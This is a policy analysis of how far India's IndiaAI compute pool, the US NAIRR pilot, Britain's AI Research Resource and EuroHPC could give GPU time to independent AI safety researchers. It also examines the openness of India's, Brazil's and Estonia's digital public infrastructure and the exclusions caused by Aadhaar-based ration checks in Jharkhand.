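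Samdub sees the neglect of hardware as a basic weakness of the Indian model. Even if a software-only approach succeeded completely, the largest technology companies would still control the hardware it runs on. Samdub argues that connecting suppliers works when established competitors are weak, or when plenty of supply exists but buyers cannot easily find it. India and Brazil relied largely on cash before UPI and Pix, so the new systems had little to displace. An Indian network that charges no commission has had some success matching passengers with drivers, who already had vehicles, but better matching cannot produce a chip factory or a large cloud company.

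European proposals give an idea of what including the hardware might cost. Two groups have proposed programmes called EuroStack that cover everything from chips to applications. One group wants a public fund to invest €300 billion over ten years. Samdub warns that this approach could copy the resource-intensive model of the American companies it is supposed to challenge.

Samdub's objection is convincing for a country that wants to stop depending on foreign technology, but safety researchers need much less than that. The low estimate of their needs, 2,000 GPUs, is about a twentieth of the 38,000 in India's pool. A government could buy or rent that many from existing suppliers without first building a chip industry. For a field of this size, the main obstacles are finding the money and deciding to spend it on safety research.

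### The layer above the hardware

Supporters of the comparison can reply that the part worth sharing is the software and rules for using the chips, which make up most of Jain's first phase. Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* adds that marketplaces for computing power do have network effects, because buyers and sellers prefer to trade where others already trade. GPUs would remain scarce, but a directory would become more useful as more suppliers joined it.

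A directory would be most useful to safety researchers if it listed public and donated computing power alongside commercial offers, since commercial prices alone would be of little use to an academic who can't afford them. It could also show how many connected GPUs each supplier has, when they are available, and whether the supplier permits experiments that remove a model's safeguards.

A single application to several programmes could save more time, because Alice would have to prove that she works at a university and describe her project only once. Aadhaar is a partial precedent because many organisations rely on the same identity check. Jain points to the US National AI Research Resource, which already offers a common portal to resources from different providers. Each programme would still have to decide whom to support, and a single application could do harm if a rejection by one programme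 counted at all the others.

Portable accounts would let researchers move between suppliers with the same login, files and settings. On UPI, customers can change apps and keep their bank accounts. Moving an AI project is harder, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes and some cloud companies charge customers to take data out. Rajagopalan and colleagues heard that a few customers had switched to Indian suppliers to avoid these fees. A public programme could require every supplier it pays to waive them.

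Common software is the closest match to the payments model, because any number of people can use it at once. Tested tools for running a cluster could spare each laboratory the work that took start-ups three or four engineers. Any number of people can also use some results of computing, such as trained models. Training uses up GPU-hours, but once a team has published a model, other researchers can study it without repeating the training. The shared base models that Geodesic's results point towards would therefore be a better candidate for DPI than the GPUs that trained them.

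| Feature | Payments and identity | Computing power | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more use | A few short messages | A GPU that nobody else can use for that hour | No |
| Effect of one more user | Another person to pay | A longer queue once the pool is busy | No, apart from the early gains from pooling |
| Lifespan | Standards can last for decades | Chips fall behind within years | Only for the standards |
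| Source | Software that a country can write itself | Mostly imported chips | Only for the software |
| Finding a supplier | Many apps and banks on one network | A directory of available GPUs | Yes, if supply exists |
| Proving who you are | One identity check that many services accept | One application that several programmes accept | Yes, but each programme must still choose |
| Changing supplier | A new app with the same bank account | The same login and files on other machines | Partly, because large files are slow and sometimes costly to move |
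| Shared tools | Common message formats and software | Common cluster software, tests and trained models | Yes |

The features that carry over could add substantial computing time where GPUs sit idle. If better matching raised the use of 2,000 GPUs from 50% to 60%, researchers would gain about 1.75 million GPU-hours a year, more than the whole CAIS cluster supplies at half use. The amount of idle capacity a directory could reveal is uncertain. Mohanty reports suspicions that India's national supercomputers were underused, but no reliable figures to confirm them. Even at full use, 2,000 GPUs provide only 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, so any increase beyond that would require more chips.

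## How much have national compute programmes given researchers?

India has gone furthest in modelling access to computing power on its payments system. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private companies offer their GPUs through a common pool, and users apply for them on one website. Britain and the European Union rely mainly on machines that public bodies own, while the American pilot combines public machines with donations from companies.

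### How the Indian scheme works

The government asks cloud companies to bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the rate for that chip, and other companies can join by matching it. NeGD (2025), a government agency for digital services, announced more than 18,000 GPUs in early 2025, exceeding the scheme's original target of 10,000. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that after three rounds of bidding, the average rate was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour and the rate for an H100 was around 140.

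The state pays up to 40% of most users' bills, which brings the price of an H100 down to about 84 rupees an hour. Ministers usually quote a lower price, which IANS (2026) gives as about 65 rupees without distinguishing between types of chip. According to veda.ng, a personal website that compares the scheme's official records, 65 rupees is close to the price of the cheaper chips. It might also be a rough average after subsidy, since 60% of 115 rupees is 69. Either way, a researcher who needs H100s can expect to pay more than the price ministers quote.

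To apply, a user logs in through an existing government service such as DigiLocker, India's digital document wallet, and submits documents to show she is eligible. According to IndiaAI, the body that runs the scheme, officials check these documents before she can request computing power. She then draws up a draft bill from the list of rates and asks for a subsidy. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila, reports that requests under 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic approval once a month, while a committee reviews larger ones.

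Alice's project needs eight GPUs for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours, so it would go to the committee. On H100s it would cost about 806,000 rupees, and she would have to pay about 484,000 of that. The shared login and the common list of rates are the parts of the scheme that most resemble India's payment and identity systems.

### How much India has granted

By August 2026, the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to train two of O'Brien and colleagues' models with some time left to study them. A few large projects could account for much of the total, so the typical grant may be far smaller.

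The pool could supply much more than this. It had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, according to IANS. If 38,000 GPUs ran all year, they would provide about 333 million GPU-hours, so the sanctioned total is 2.8% of one year's capacity. The government sanctioned that total over about 17 months, starting when the portal opened in March 2025.

The pool is probably busier than this ratio suggests, because the total seems to leave out the largest grants. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reports that Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds language models for India, received 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects. The government has not explained the discrepancy, but the parliamentary reply that ANI's story reports lists 20 proposals for foundation models (large general-purpose models) separately from the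 237 projects, and probably counts their computing time separately too.

The subsidies are further evidence for this. *Number of Our Users*, a page on the IndiaAI portal, gives the total subsidy as 13.26 billion rupees. If all 9.318 million GPU-hours had been on H100s, their full price would have been about 1.3 billion rupees, or about a tenth of the subsidy. The state would normally have paid 40% of that price, or about 0.5 billion rupees.

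The government can cover the full price of computing for companies building foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Two builders, Sarvam and BharatGen, might account for most of the subsidy. PIB, the government's press office, values the support for Sarvam at 2.47 billion rupees. Tarry Singh's *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026) gives 10.59 billion for BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The two sums total 13.05 billion rupees, close to the portal's total, but BharatGen's share may cover more than computing and depends on the consortium meeting agreed milestones.

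At full price, the entire 13.26 billion rupees would buy about 95 million H100 GPU-hours, or 28% of one year's capacity. This rough estimate is probably a better guide than the 2.8% to how much of the pool the government has promised. The 2.8% matters more to an independent researcher, because it appears to cover the ordinary projects she would compete with.

Safety researchers could still benefit from the large grants. Sarvam used the scheme's GPUs to train two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and published both. The larger one would fit on three 80-gigabyte GPUs, so a small research group could examine it. But India does not guarantee this. Model builders keep the intellectual property, and Takshashila reports that the portal does not require users to share their models or datasets.

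It is also unclear how many of the enrolled GPUs are ready to use. Companies had installed about 17,300 of an approved 34,333 by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The government does not appear to have published a later count. Even if only those 17,300 had been running, the 9.318 million GPU-hours would be about 6% of a year's capacity, so slow installation can explain only part of the gap.

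### Idle GPUs and waiting companies

In February 2026, Takshashila reported that the portal had just over 300 users and that 15,114 of roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. veda.ng gives different figures, taken from an Economic Times report that cited a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418.

The two accounts may disagree only about the meaning of "in use". Takshashila's figure is 38% of the pool, the same share that the letter describes as assigned. If the definition is the only difference, about four in ten assigned GPUs were not being used by their recipients. IndiaAI could settle this by publishing regular usage figures. It promised some for the "next quarter", but they had still not appeared in July 2026, according to *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling*. veda.ng observes that India judges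 UPI and Aadhaar by completed payments and identity checks, but judges the compute scheme by GPUs enrolled and money approved.

telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blames the low use on slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Takshashila puts more weight on bureaucracy. It argues that a subsidy lowers the price of a GPU-hour but forces officials to vet applicants, so users pay partly in time. These explanations are plausible for research groups. A doctoral student can miss a conference deadline while she waits for a committee, and many academics have no cloud budget from which to pay their 60%.

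Some users also find the service hard to rely on. For *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) interviewed executives and researchers who work with or near the scheme. A consultant, Abhijeet Kate, complained that users could lease GPUs for only seven days at a time, which is risky for companies that are fine-tuning models. O'Brien and colleagues' five-day training run would fit, but Alice's 30-day project would need five leases, and she might find the GPUs taken when one ended. The limit cannot apply to everyone, since Sarvam received its GPUs for six months and the official price list includes monthly rates.

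Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that earlier breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer, had made reliability as important as buying chips. He also said that much of the pool's hardware was better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. The hardware claim seems too pessimistic about the first round of bidding, in which 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs were H100s or newer H200s, by Business Standard's count, and both types are good for training. An individual user may still be unable to get enough of them in one place.

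*Hyperscaler Heaven*, an October 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, offers the simpler explanation that Indian companies don't yet need much AI computing. A senior official seemed to agree that month, telling Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government planned to encourage suppliers to sell their capacity worldwide at commercial rates until domestic demand grew.

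Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian start-ups could not get enough GPUs. Founders and investors described waits of three or four months. Sheetal Lalwani of Juspay, a payments technology company, said suppliers had told him to expect GPUs in three to six months. Cost was not the main problem, because young start-ups had free credits from cloud companies and older ones such as Juspay could pay.

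These accounts are compatible if the companies want something the pool doesn't offer. The robotics firm CynLr was waiting for physical cards, which a website that rents out computing time cannot supply. Other companies want steady capacity for years. One investor told Business Standard that a three-year commitment made GPUs easier to get, but that start-ups struggled to predict their needs that far ahead. Weak demand alone is therefore a poor explanation for the idle GPUs. But the quotations come from a handful of people, so they don't show that overall demand in India is high.

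The government has changed the terms of its latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs. An official told Business Standard that the state would buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and give it to start-ups, academics and others as they applied. If it bought every hour, it would have 438 million GPU-hours. At the average rate of 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, almost half the mission's budget.

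Under the earlier rounds, a supplier lost money when its GPUs sat idle. Under the new one, the government takes on much of that risk, which removes one of the advantages Davies and Vipra saw in subsidising private suppliers. But once the government has bought GPU time that nobody else wants, it saves very little by denying it to a researcher who cannot pay. It is not yet clear whether academics will still have to cover part of the price.

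### Safety work under the Indian scheme

IANS reported 13 projects on "responsible AI" in March 2026, but didn't say how many GPU-hours they had received, if any. The term can also cover fairness and privacy work that has little to do with dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Even if all 13 had received the scheme's average grant, they would have had about 510,000 GPU-hours in total, or 6% of the low estimate of what safety researchers could use in a year.

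The IndiaAI Mission has earmarked only about 0.2% of its budget, or roughly 200 million rupees, for its "Safe & Trusted AI" programme, according to veda.ng's comparison of the official figures. Spent entirely on H100s at 140 rupees an hour, that would buy about 1.5 million GPU-hours, but it also has to pay for people and everything else.

NeGD announced a national AI safety institute in early 2025. Eighteen months later, a minister told parliament that the government was still setting it up, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The institute could eventually become a large user of the pool, or help choose which outside safety projects get time on it.

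Subbarao has suggested giving a basic allocation, with few formalities, to researchers who work on safety or on models for India's languages. He warned that a first-come, first-served system favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. His idea would suit small projects particularly well. If the allocation were 480 GPU-hours, or four GPUs for five days, providing it to 500 people would take 240,000 GPU-hours, less than 3% of what the scheme has sanctioned for ordinary projects.

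### The American pilot

The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on public supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other help from companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. That is around 360 a year, about twice India's rate of 237 projects in 17 months, although some of the American recipients were running courses.

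The number of recipients is a poor guide to how much computing power they received. If each of the 900 had used as much as Alice's project, the total would be 5.2 million GPU-hours, or about 2.1 million a year, but it could be a hundred times smaller if each had received only enough for a classroom exercise. A single figure in GPU-hours is also hard to calculate because the pilot draws on many kinds of machines and donated services.

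American researchers can also get public compute through ACCESS, an older National Science Foundation programme that offers grants of several sizes. A first project can get a small grant quickly, while large grants go through competitive review. This resembles India's division between automatic approval and a committee. According to Allen and Taufer, ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions. However, it serves every branch of science, and its figures don't list AI safety separately.

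The pilot's first call for research proposals asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the government announced an initial 35 projects in May 2024. "Trustworthy" is a broad word, and the projects covered subjects such as deepfake detection and medical diagnosis as well as AI safety. The call shows that a public programme can give safety priority when it invites applications, but the number and titles of the projects don't show how many GPU-hours went to research on dangerous models.

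Unlike programmes that offer only chips, the pilot can help with some of the fees for querying closed models. Lavinda included it among the schemes that give researchers access to AI products.

In September 2026, the National Science Foundation chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a new operations centre for NAIRR, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Allen and Taufer report that the operations centre is working out how a permanent national resource will operate. The centre could start recording GPU-hours by research topic before the permanent service opens, which would be much easier than reconstructing them later from old applications.

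### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource started with two machines. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. If both ran continuously, they could supply about 57 million GPU-hours a year, 48 million of them from Isambard-AI.

GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn are not interchangeable. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools that is necessary for using Nvidia's GPUs, according to Davies and Vipra. Dawn's Intel chips need different tools. A safety researcher whose code already works on an H100 could probably move it to Isambard-AI without much trouble, but might spend weeks adapting it to Dawn. Dawn is therefore more useful to groups with a good software engineer or a project long enough to justify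 the effort.

Most safety experiments are small relative to Isambard-AI's capacity. The whole machine could supply the roughly 57,000 GPU-hours for Geodesic's four main training runs in ten and a half hours. It would need about 35 hours for all the training that O'Brien and colleagues paid for, about 190,000 GPU-hours at market prices, and an hour and a half for the estimated 8,100 GPU-hours needed to test an agent's hacking skills thoroughly.

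Safety researchers share Isambard-AI with projects in medicine, climate science and the development of new AI models, and a large job may have to wait until enough chips are free at the same time. Even with its access to Isambard, Geodesic did not have enough compute for repeat runs. Running everything two more times would have added 114,000 GPU-hours, equal to 21 hours of the machine's full capacity.

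AISI is in a stronger position than outside researchers because the government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource when it set up the institute in 2023. That is the clearest commitment to safety work in any of these programmes, but priority only affects who goes first, so it isn't a measure of how many GPU-hours AISI uses. It also doesn't automatically help a university group or a small non-profit. Geodesic's experiment is good evidence that outside safety researchers can get substantial time on Isambard, though one success doesn't show how many others applied and failed, or how long they waited.

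A breakdown of the resource's GPU-hours by field does not seem to be public. Davies and Vipra take a favourable view of machines like Isambard-AI for safety research. Isambard-AI's size makes that view easy to believe, but testing it would require records of applications, grants and actual use that list safety separately.

### Europe's AI Factories

The European Union has the largest publicly owned machines of the four. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, has bought supercomputers with member states since 2018. Davies and Vipra describe the system as designed to let researchers use machines across national borders. A scientist in Portugal can apply for time on a supercomputer in Finland. In that respect it is closer to a payments network than India's pool is, although applicants still need approval.

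EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 of the same chips that Isambard-AI uses. At full use it could supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year. Germany keeps part of that time, and AI researchers share the machine with scientists in other fields.

AI Factories are centres that combine these supercomputers with training and technical support. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them. They are meant largely for start-ups and small companies, which can apply by one of three routes depending on how much computing time they need. The smallest grant is 5,000 GPU-hours, the middle route goes up to 50,000, and larger requests need a fuller review. University researchers mostly apply through separate calls for scientific projects.

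The smallest grant would cover nearly all fine-tuning attacks and a good deal of interpretability research. The middle route would cover three of the training runs by O'Brien and colleagues, but Geodesic's four runs would slightly exceed it. EuroHPC's target was to answer the smaller requests within days, much faster than India's monthly approvals, but a record of how long applicants actually waited would be better evidence.

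EuroHPC does not seem to report how much of this time has gone to AI safety. A start-up that tests the safety of other firms' models could apply to an AI Factory, but it would count as an industrial user of AI, just like a start-up making a chatbot for dentists. The programme's main purpose is to help European industry adopt and build AI, so a safety researcher would have to fit her work into categories designed for other aims.

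### Supply and demand

The table compares the four programmes. Capacity assumes that every chip runs all year, which no real machine manages.

| Programme | Capacity in GPU-hours a year | Known grants and reach | Known support for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | 333 million, if all 38,000 GPUs are working | 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, and apparently separate grants to model builders | 13 "responsible AI" projects, with no figure for GPU-hours |
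| NAIRR pilot | No single figure | About 900 teams and educators in two and a half years | Theme of the first call, with no figure for GPU-hours |
| AI Research Resource | 57 million from Isambard-AI and Dawn | No overall figure | Priority for AISI, and Geodesic's experiment |
| EuroHPC | 210 million from JUPITER alone | Grants to companies from 5,000 to more than 50,000 GPU-hours | No figure |

Independent safety researchers worldwide could use 8.8 million GPU-hours a year on a low estimate and 140 million on a high one. The low figure is about 3% of the Indian pool's nominal capacity, 4% of JUPITER's and 15% of what the two British machines could supply. The high figure is more than twice the British capacity and two-thirds of JUPITER's, so no government could supply that much without displacing much other research or buying many more chips.

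Supply looks much tighter when measured by what users have received. India sanctioned its 9.3 million GPU-hours for ordinary projects at about 6.6 million a year. That annual figure covers every subject from farming to health care, yet it is less than the low estimate of what safety researchers alone could use. If safety researchers received 1% of it, they would have about 66,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 11 projects like Alice's.

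The idle part of India's pool is far larger than that. According to IndiaAI's letter to suppliers, users had been assigned about 5,200 GPUs that they were not running. Over a year, those GPUs could supply 46 million GPU-hours, five times the low estimate. Some were probably waiting for a project to begin, and others may be cheap chips with too little memory for large models. But even if four-fifths were unsuitable, the rest could supply about 9 million GPU-hours a year without any new purchases.

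A worldwide comparison also exaggerates the burden on any one country. National programmes mostly serve residents of their own country, and the low estimate assumes 500 researchers spread across many countries. If 125 of them worked in Britain, they would use about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, or just under 5% of Isambard-AI's full capacity. With that share, Britain could give each of them the equivalent of four GPUs for half the year, and let those with larger experiments use a hundred or more GPUs for a few days at a time.

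## How open has digital public infrastructure been, and who would get in?

Even if a country has enough GPUs for its safety researchers, they still need accounts to use them. Supporters of DPI usually describe it as open, which can mean at least four things: outside organisations are free to connect their own services, the owner publishes the source code so that programmers can check or copy it, citizens have a right to inspect the operator's decisions and financial records, or ordinary people can use the system easily. A system can be open in some of these ways but not others. Most people in India find UPI easy to use, for example, but its code is closed and its operator says the country's freedom-of-information law does not apply to it.

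### Connections and source code

Estonia's X-Road is a useful comparison for the Indian and Brazilian systems. Public agencies and companies in Estonia have used it to exchange data since 2001. Each member runs a server that signs and encrypts its requests. A pharmacy's request for a prescription record goes straight to the health database, whereas every UPI payment passes through NPCI's switch.

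None of these systems lets everyone connect. A UPI app needs NPCI's authorisation and a member bank, and an organisation that wants to check identities through Aadhaar needs UIDAI's approval. An X-Road member has to register with a state agency and then get permission from each organisation whose data it wants. Brazil's central bank also controls who joins Pix, but it requires every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to take part, so a dominant bank could not keep its customers off the network. These controls are reasonable, because a careless member could lose people's money or leak their records.

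Estonia published X-Road's core code in 2016 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and Finland and Iceland now run the same software. Brazil's central bank publishes the specifications that banks need to connect to Pix, but not the software that settles payments.

India's record is worse. SFLC.in's *DPI*, a blog post from India's Software Freedom Law Centre, concludes that "all the layers of India's DPI matrix largely remain closed-source". The post gives no layer-by-layer evidence, so it is better treated as an informed opinion than as an audit. It does clear up the common misconception that a system built with open-source tools must itself be open. NPCI built its switch with a good deal of open-source software, but outsiders cannot read the switch's code. People also mistake Aadhaar for open source, partly because an Indian institute has released MOSIP, an open-source identity platform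 for other countries, but the two systems have different code.

Companies have been able to build on UPI despite its closed code because they only need to know which messages to send, not how NPCI's switch works. But because the code is closed, outside experts cannot look for faults in the switch, and other countries cannot simply copy it.

### Is UPI's operator subject to freedom-of-information law?

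In practice, NPCI is not subject to India's Right to Information Act, because the Central Information Commission ruled in its favour in 2019 and no court appears to have overturned the ruling. Two writers for The India Forum dispute the ruling. They point out that NPCI accepts its status as a government company, since the state's Comptroller and Auditor General appoints its auditor. They also quote P. Chidambaram, who as finance minister told parliament during the debate on the payments law that NPCI would be "a public sector corporation".

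NPCI has gone further and argued in the Madras High Court that it is not part of the "state" as the constitution defines it. If that is right, citizens cannot ask a high court to protect their fundamental rights against NPCI. The foundation behind Digi Yatra, a face-recognition system for Indian airports, also claims that the Right to Information Act does not apply to it.

A recent case about a different company weakens NPCI's position. Thapliyal (2026), in *National Stocks Exchange Is 'Public Authority' Under Right To Information Act*, reported that the Delhi High Court ruled in July that India's National Stock Exchange is a public authority under the Act. The court's *National Stock Exchange of India Ltd versus Central Information Commission & Ors* (2026) describes how a single judge reached the same conclusion in 2010. The judge reasoned that the government had constituted the exchange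 as an authority, because a regulator had formally recognised it under a securities law, and that the government also controlled it. The judge treated ownership, control and substantial public funding as separate tests, any one of which would be enough to make a body a public authority.

A citizen could make both arguments about NPCI, since the central bank authorised it under a payments law and state banks own most of it. The argument from control and ownership is stronger, because the central bank also authorises private card networks such as Visa, which few people would call a public authority. But the July ruling covers only the exchange, and the commission or a court would have to apply it to NPCI before anything changed.

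NPCI publishes some records on its website, including its *Form MGT-7*, the annual return that Indian companies have to file. A reader can learn from such a return who owns and directs the company, but not why NPCI turned down a particular app.

The other operators have less room to refuse requests for information. Parliament established UIDAI by law in 2016, so the Right to Information Act covers it. Similar laws cover Brazil's central bank and the Estonian agency that runs X-Road.

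### Biometric checks on food rations

People who cannot use a payment app can often pay in cash. Identity checks can do more harm, because a person who fails one may lose something she is entitled to. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where most rural households are entitled to subsidised grain. Households could collect their grain by showing a ration card until 2016, when the state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar at ration shops.

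The state introduced the checks at different times in 132 sub-districts, and researchers chose at random which would start early. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) therefore compares otherwise similar places with and without the checks. The team surveyed 3,901 households in ten districts.

The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage, the grain that goes missing between government warehouses and households, but they made collecting food slower and more costly. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the three economists' reply to critics in Ideas for India, puts the increase in exclusion at 2.4%. Those affected were mainly households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar before the checks began.

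In 2017, the state began using the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced its deliveries accordingly. Corruption fell, but many households also received less food. Muralidharan and his co-authors estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. This evidence is weaker because the state did not randomise the change, so the economists compared results before and after it. They later agreed with their critics that they should have distinguished more clearly between this comparison and the randomised one.

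The state also cancelled ration cards that it considered fake, including 144,161 of about 2.45 million cards (5.9%) in the ten districts. The survey happened to include 213 cancelled cards. Of these, 187 (88%) belonged to real households, and interviewers could not trace the households behind the other 26. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true share is very likely above 80%. If 88% is right, the state cancelled the cards of about 127,000 real households in these districts.

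A household can be real and still be ineligible. In a rejoinder, also published by Ideas for India, the critics accept this point but expect that few of the households were ineligible. They add that the unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and that officials did not tell these families about the cancellations.

The government does not seem to have answered the study in detail. According to Business Standard's *90 pc ration cards cancelled in J''kand genuine*, Jharkhand's food minister said the state was still working to cancel duplicate cards. The national government has defended biometric checks in general. In the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *E-KYC Process* (2024), a minister told parliament that checking ration-card holders against Aadhaar "does not lead to any marginalization" and removes only ineligible people, which makes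 room for others. The Crossbill reports that the same minister said in another reply that no state had reported cancelling a card solely because someone failed to complete the check. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar, the most trusted digital ID in the world* (2023) lists alternatives to fingerprints, including face scans, iris scans and codes sent by phone.

These alternatives should help some people whose fingerprints do not scan well. But the claim that nobody loses out is hard to accept without figures, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology earlier told parliament that the food department had no data on failed biometric checks. The food department has told states not to refuse anyone grain because of a failed check. Yet IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a notice from March 2025 that gave states about five weeks to check every cardholder or risk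 losing subsidies and grain. That pressure gives states a reason to drop people they cannot check in time. States deleted 4.141 million cards as ineligible in 2025, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the Jharkhand survey to find out how many of the deleted cards belonged to real households.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| System | Can outsiders connect? | Is the code public? | Can citizens inspect decisions and accounts? | Can ordinary people use it? |
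|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | Mostly, with NPCI's approval and a member bank | Mostly not | Partly, because NPCI files company returns but rejects information requests | Mostly, with a bank account and a phone |
| Aadhaar | Partly, with UIDAI's approval | Mostly not | Mostly, under the Right to Information Act | Partly, because failed checks can cost people benefits |
| Pix | Mostly, and large banks must join | Partly, because only the specifications are public | Mostly, under Brazil's information law | Mostly, with a bank account and a phone |
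| X-Road | Mostly, with registration and each data owner's consent | Yes | Mostly, under Estonia's information law | Mostly, through the services that run on it |

The evidence of wide use is strongest for Pix, which had 148 million users in 2025. That was 70% of Brazil's population, which Samdub puts at 212 million.

### Who gets national computing time

A compute programme can be open to researchers everywhere and still serve mainly those at leading universities, as has happened in the United States. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at R1 universities (the official category for the most research-intensive) made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. They used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

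On these figures, the average R1 user received only about a fifth more computing time than the average user from elsewhere. Most of the imbalance therefore arises before computing time is allocated, when people decide whether to apply and officials decide whom to admit. The 71% does not prove unfairness, because R1 universities also employ many of the people who need large computers. The figures cover every branch of science and almost entirely predate the NAIRR pilot, so safety researchers may be distributed differently across institutions.

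Proposal writing is one likely cause. A large university has staff who prepare budgets, check the rules and collect signatures. At a small college or a new non-profit, the researcher does this work herself, often with a heavier teaching load. Allen and Taufer cite a $293 million call for proposals from the US Department of Energy, whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened. They suspect that such calls favour institutions that already have teams and partners.

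Failed proposals make the cost much higher. The National Science Foundation's success rate for research grants fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. If a compute programme were equally selective, applicants would write more than five proposals for each one that succeeded. If each proposal took a week of a researcher's time, at $3,000 a week, the writing would cost almost $16,000 per successful project. Alice's 5,760 GPU-hours would cost $14,400 on the open market, so buying them would have been cheaper overall.

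### Evaluators without an institution

Suppose Alice leaves her university to test AI models on her own. She is as capable as before, but no longer has an institutional e-mail address, a department head who can vouch for her, or an employer that can sign the terms of use. The NAIRR pilot and ACCESS expect the lead researcher to belong to an American institution. She could ask a former colleague to lead the application, but the colleague's university could then stop the project if it didn't like the results. The CAIS cluster is even harder to get into because it requires a Schmidt Sciences grant.

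Non-profit evaluators are better placed, because American programmes accept non-profit organisations as well as universities. An established body such as METR could probably qualify, but a newly formed group of three might not have the legal status or accounts that officials want to see. An evaluator's contract with a developer may also forbid publication of the results, and a public programme may refuse to pay for secret work.

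Programmes have good reasons to ask for an affiliation. Someone could use free GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, resell the time or build hacking tools, and a university can discipline an employee who does this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists providing computing power among the field's unsolved problems, and notes that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. But affiliation is a crude test of trustworthiness. India's scheme already lets applicants log in with DigiLocker, which can confirm their identity without an employer. Two established researchers could then confirm that an applicant does serious work.

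Jharkhand's experience is a reason to test whether a check prevents misuse before making it compulsory. A researcher denied compute loses far less than a family that goes without food, but officials running a compute programme face a similar choice between letting in some cheats and shutting out some honest people. They can avoid one of Jharkhand's worst mistakes by telling people why they have lost access and letting them appeal.

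Public source code would do little for Alice. Many supercomputers already use Slurm, an open-source program that decides which waiting job runs next. Officials' earlier decision to accept or reject her application matters more, and she would learn more about it from their written reasons than from any code. Once she has an account, she also needs someone to help when her software doesn't run, because a small group has no engineers to spare for managing a cluster.

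### Ways to let more people in

Small grants with quick approval would probably help the most newcomers. ACCESS requires only a short project description for its smallest grant, but a proposal of up to ten pages for its largest. An allocation of 480 GPU-hours costs about $1,200 at $2.50 an hour. That is the most the programme could lose by trusting the wrong person, and less than half the assumed cost of writing one proposal. A thousand such grants would cost $1.2 million. The operator would need an identity check to stop people from applying under several names, and systems like Aadhaar do this well. Small grants would not help a team that needs 128 connected GPUs to train a model.

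For larger projects, reviewers could reject the weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. A lottery would make it harder for officials to reject a competent project out of fear that its results might embarrass a ministry or a company, although they could still do so by calling it unsound. Reviewers would also not have to rank proposals that are almost equally good.

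A lottery does not correct for who applies. If R1 universities submitted 71% of the sound proposals, they would on average win 71% of the grants. A lottery would save applicants time only if the programme also asked for shorter proposals. An evaluator who has two weeks to test a model before its release cannot wait for the next draw, so a programme would need to reserve some compute time for urgent work.

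Publishing allocation records would cost little and make the other reforms easier to judge. ACCESS already publishes a list of current projects with the lead researcher's name, the institution and the resources granted, but the list doesn't show who was turned away. To reveal a bias against independent evaluators, a programme would also have to publish how many applications it received from each type of applicant, how many succeeded, how long applicants waited and why it rejected applications. It could do this without naming rejected applicants.

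If the public record shows that Alice is about to test a certain company's model for deception, the company could change the model or pressure her before she finishes. To reduce this risk, the programme could publish the size of her grant immediately and the title only when the project ends.

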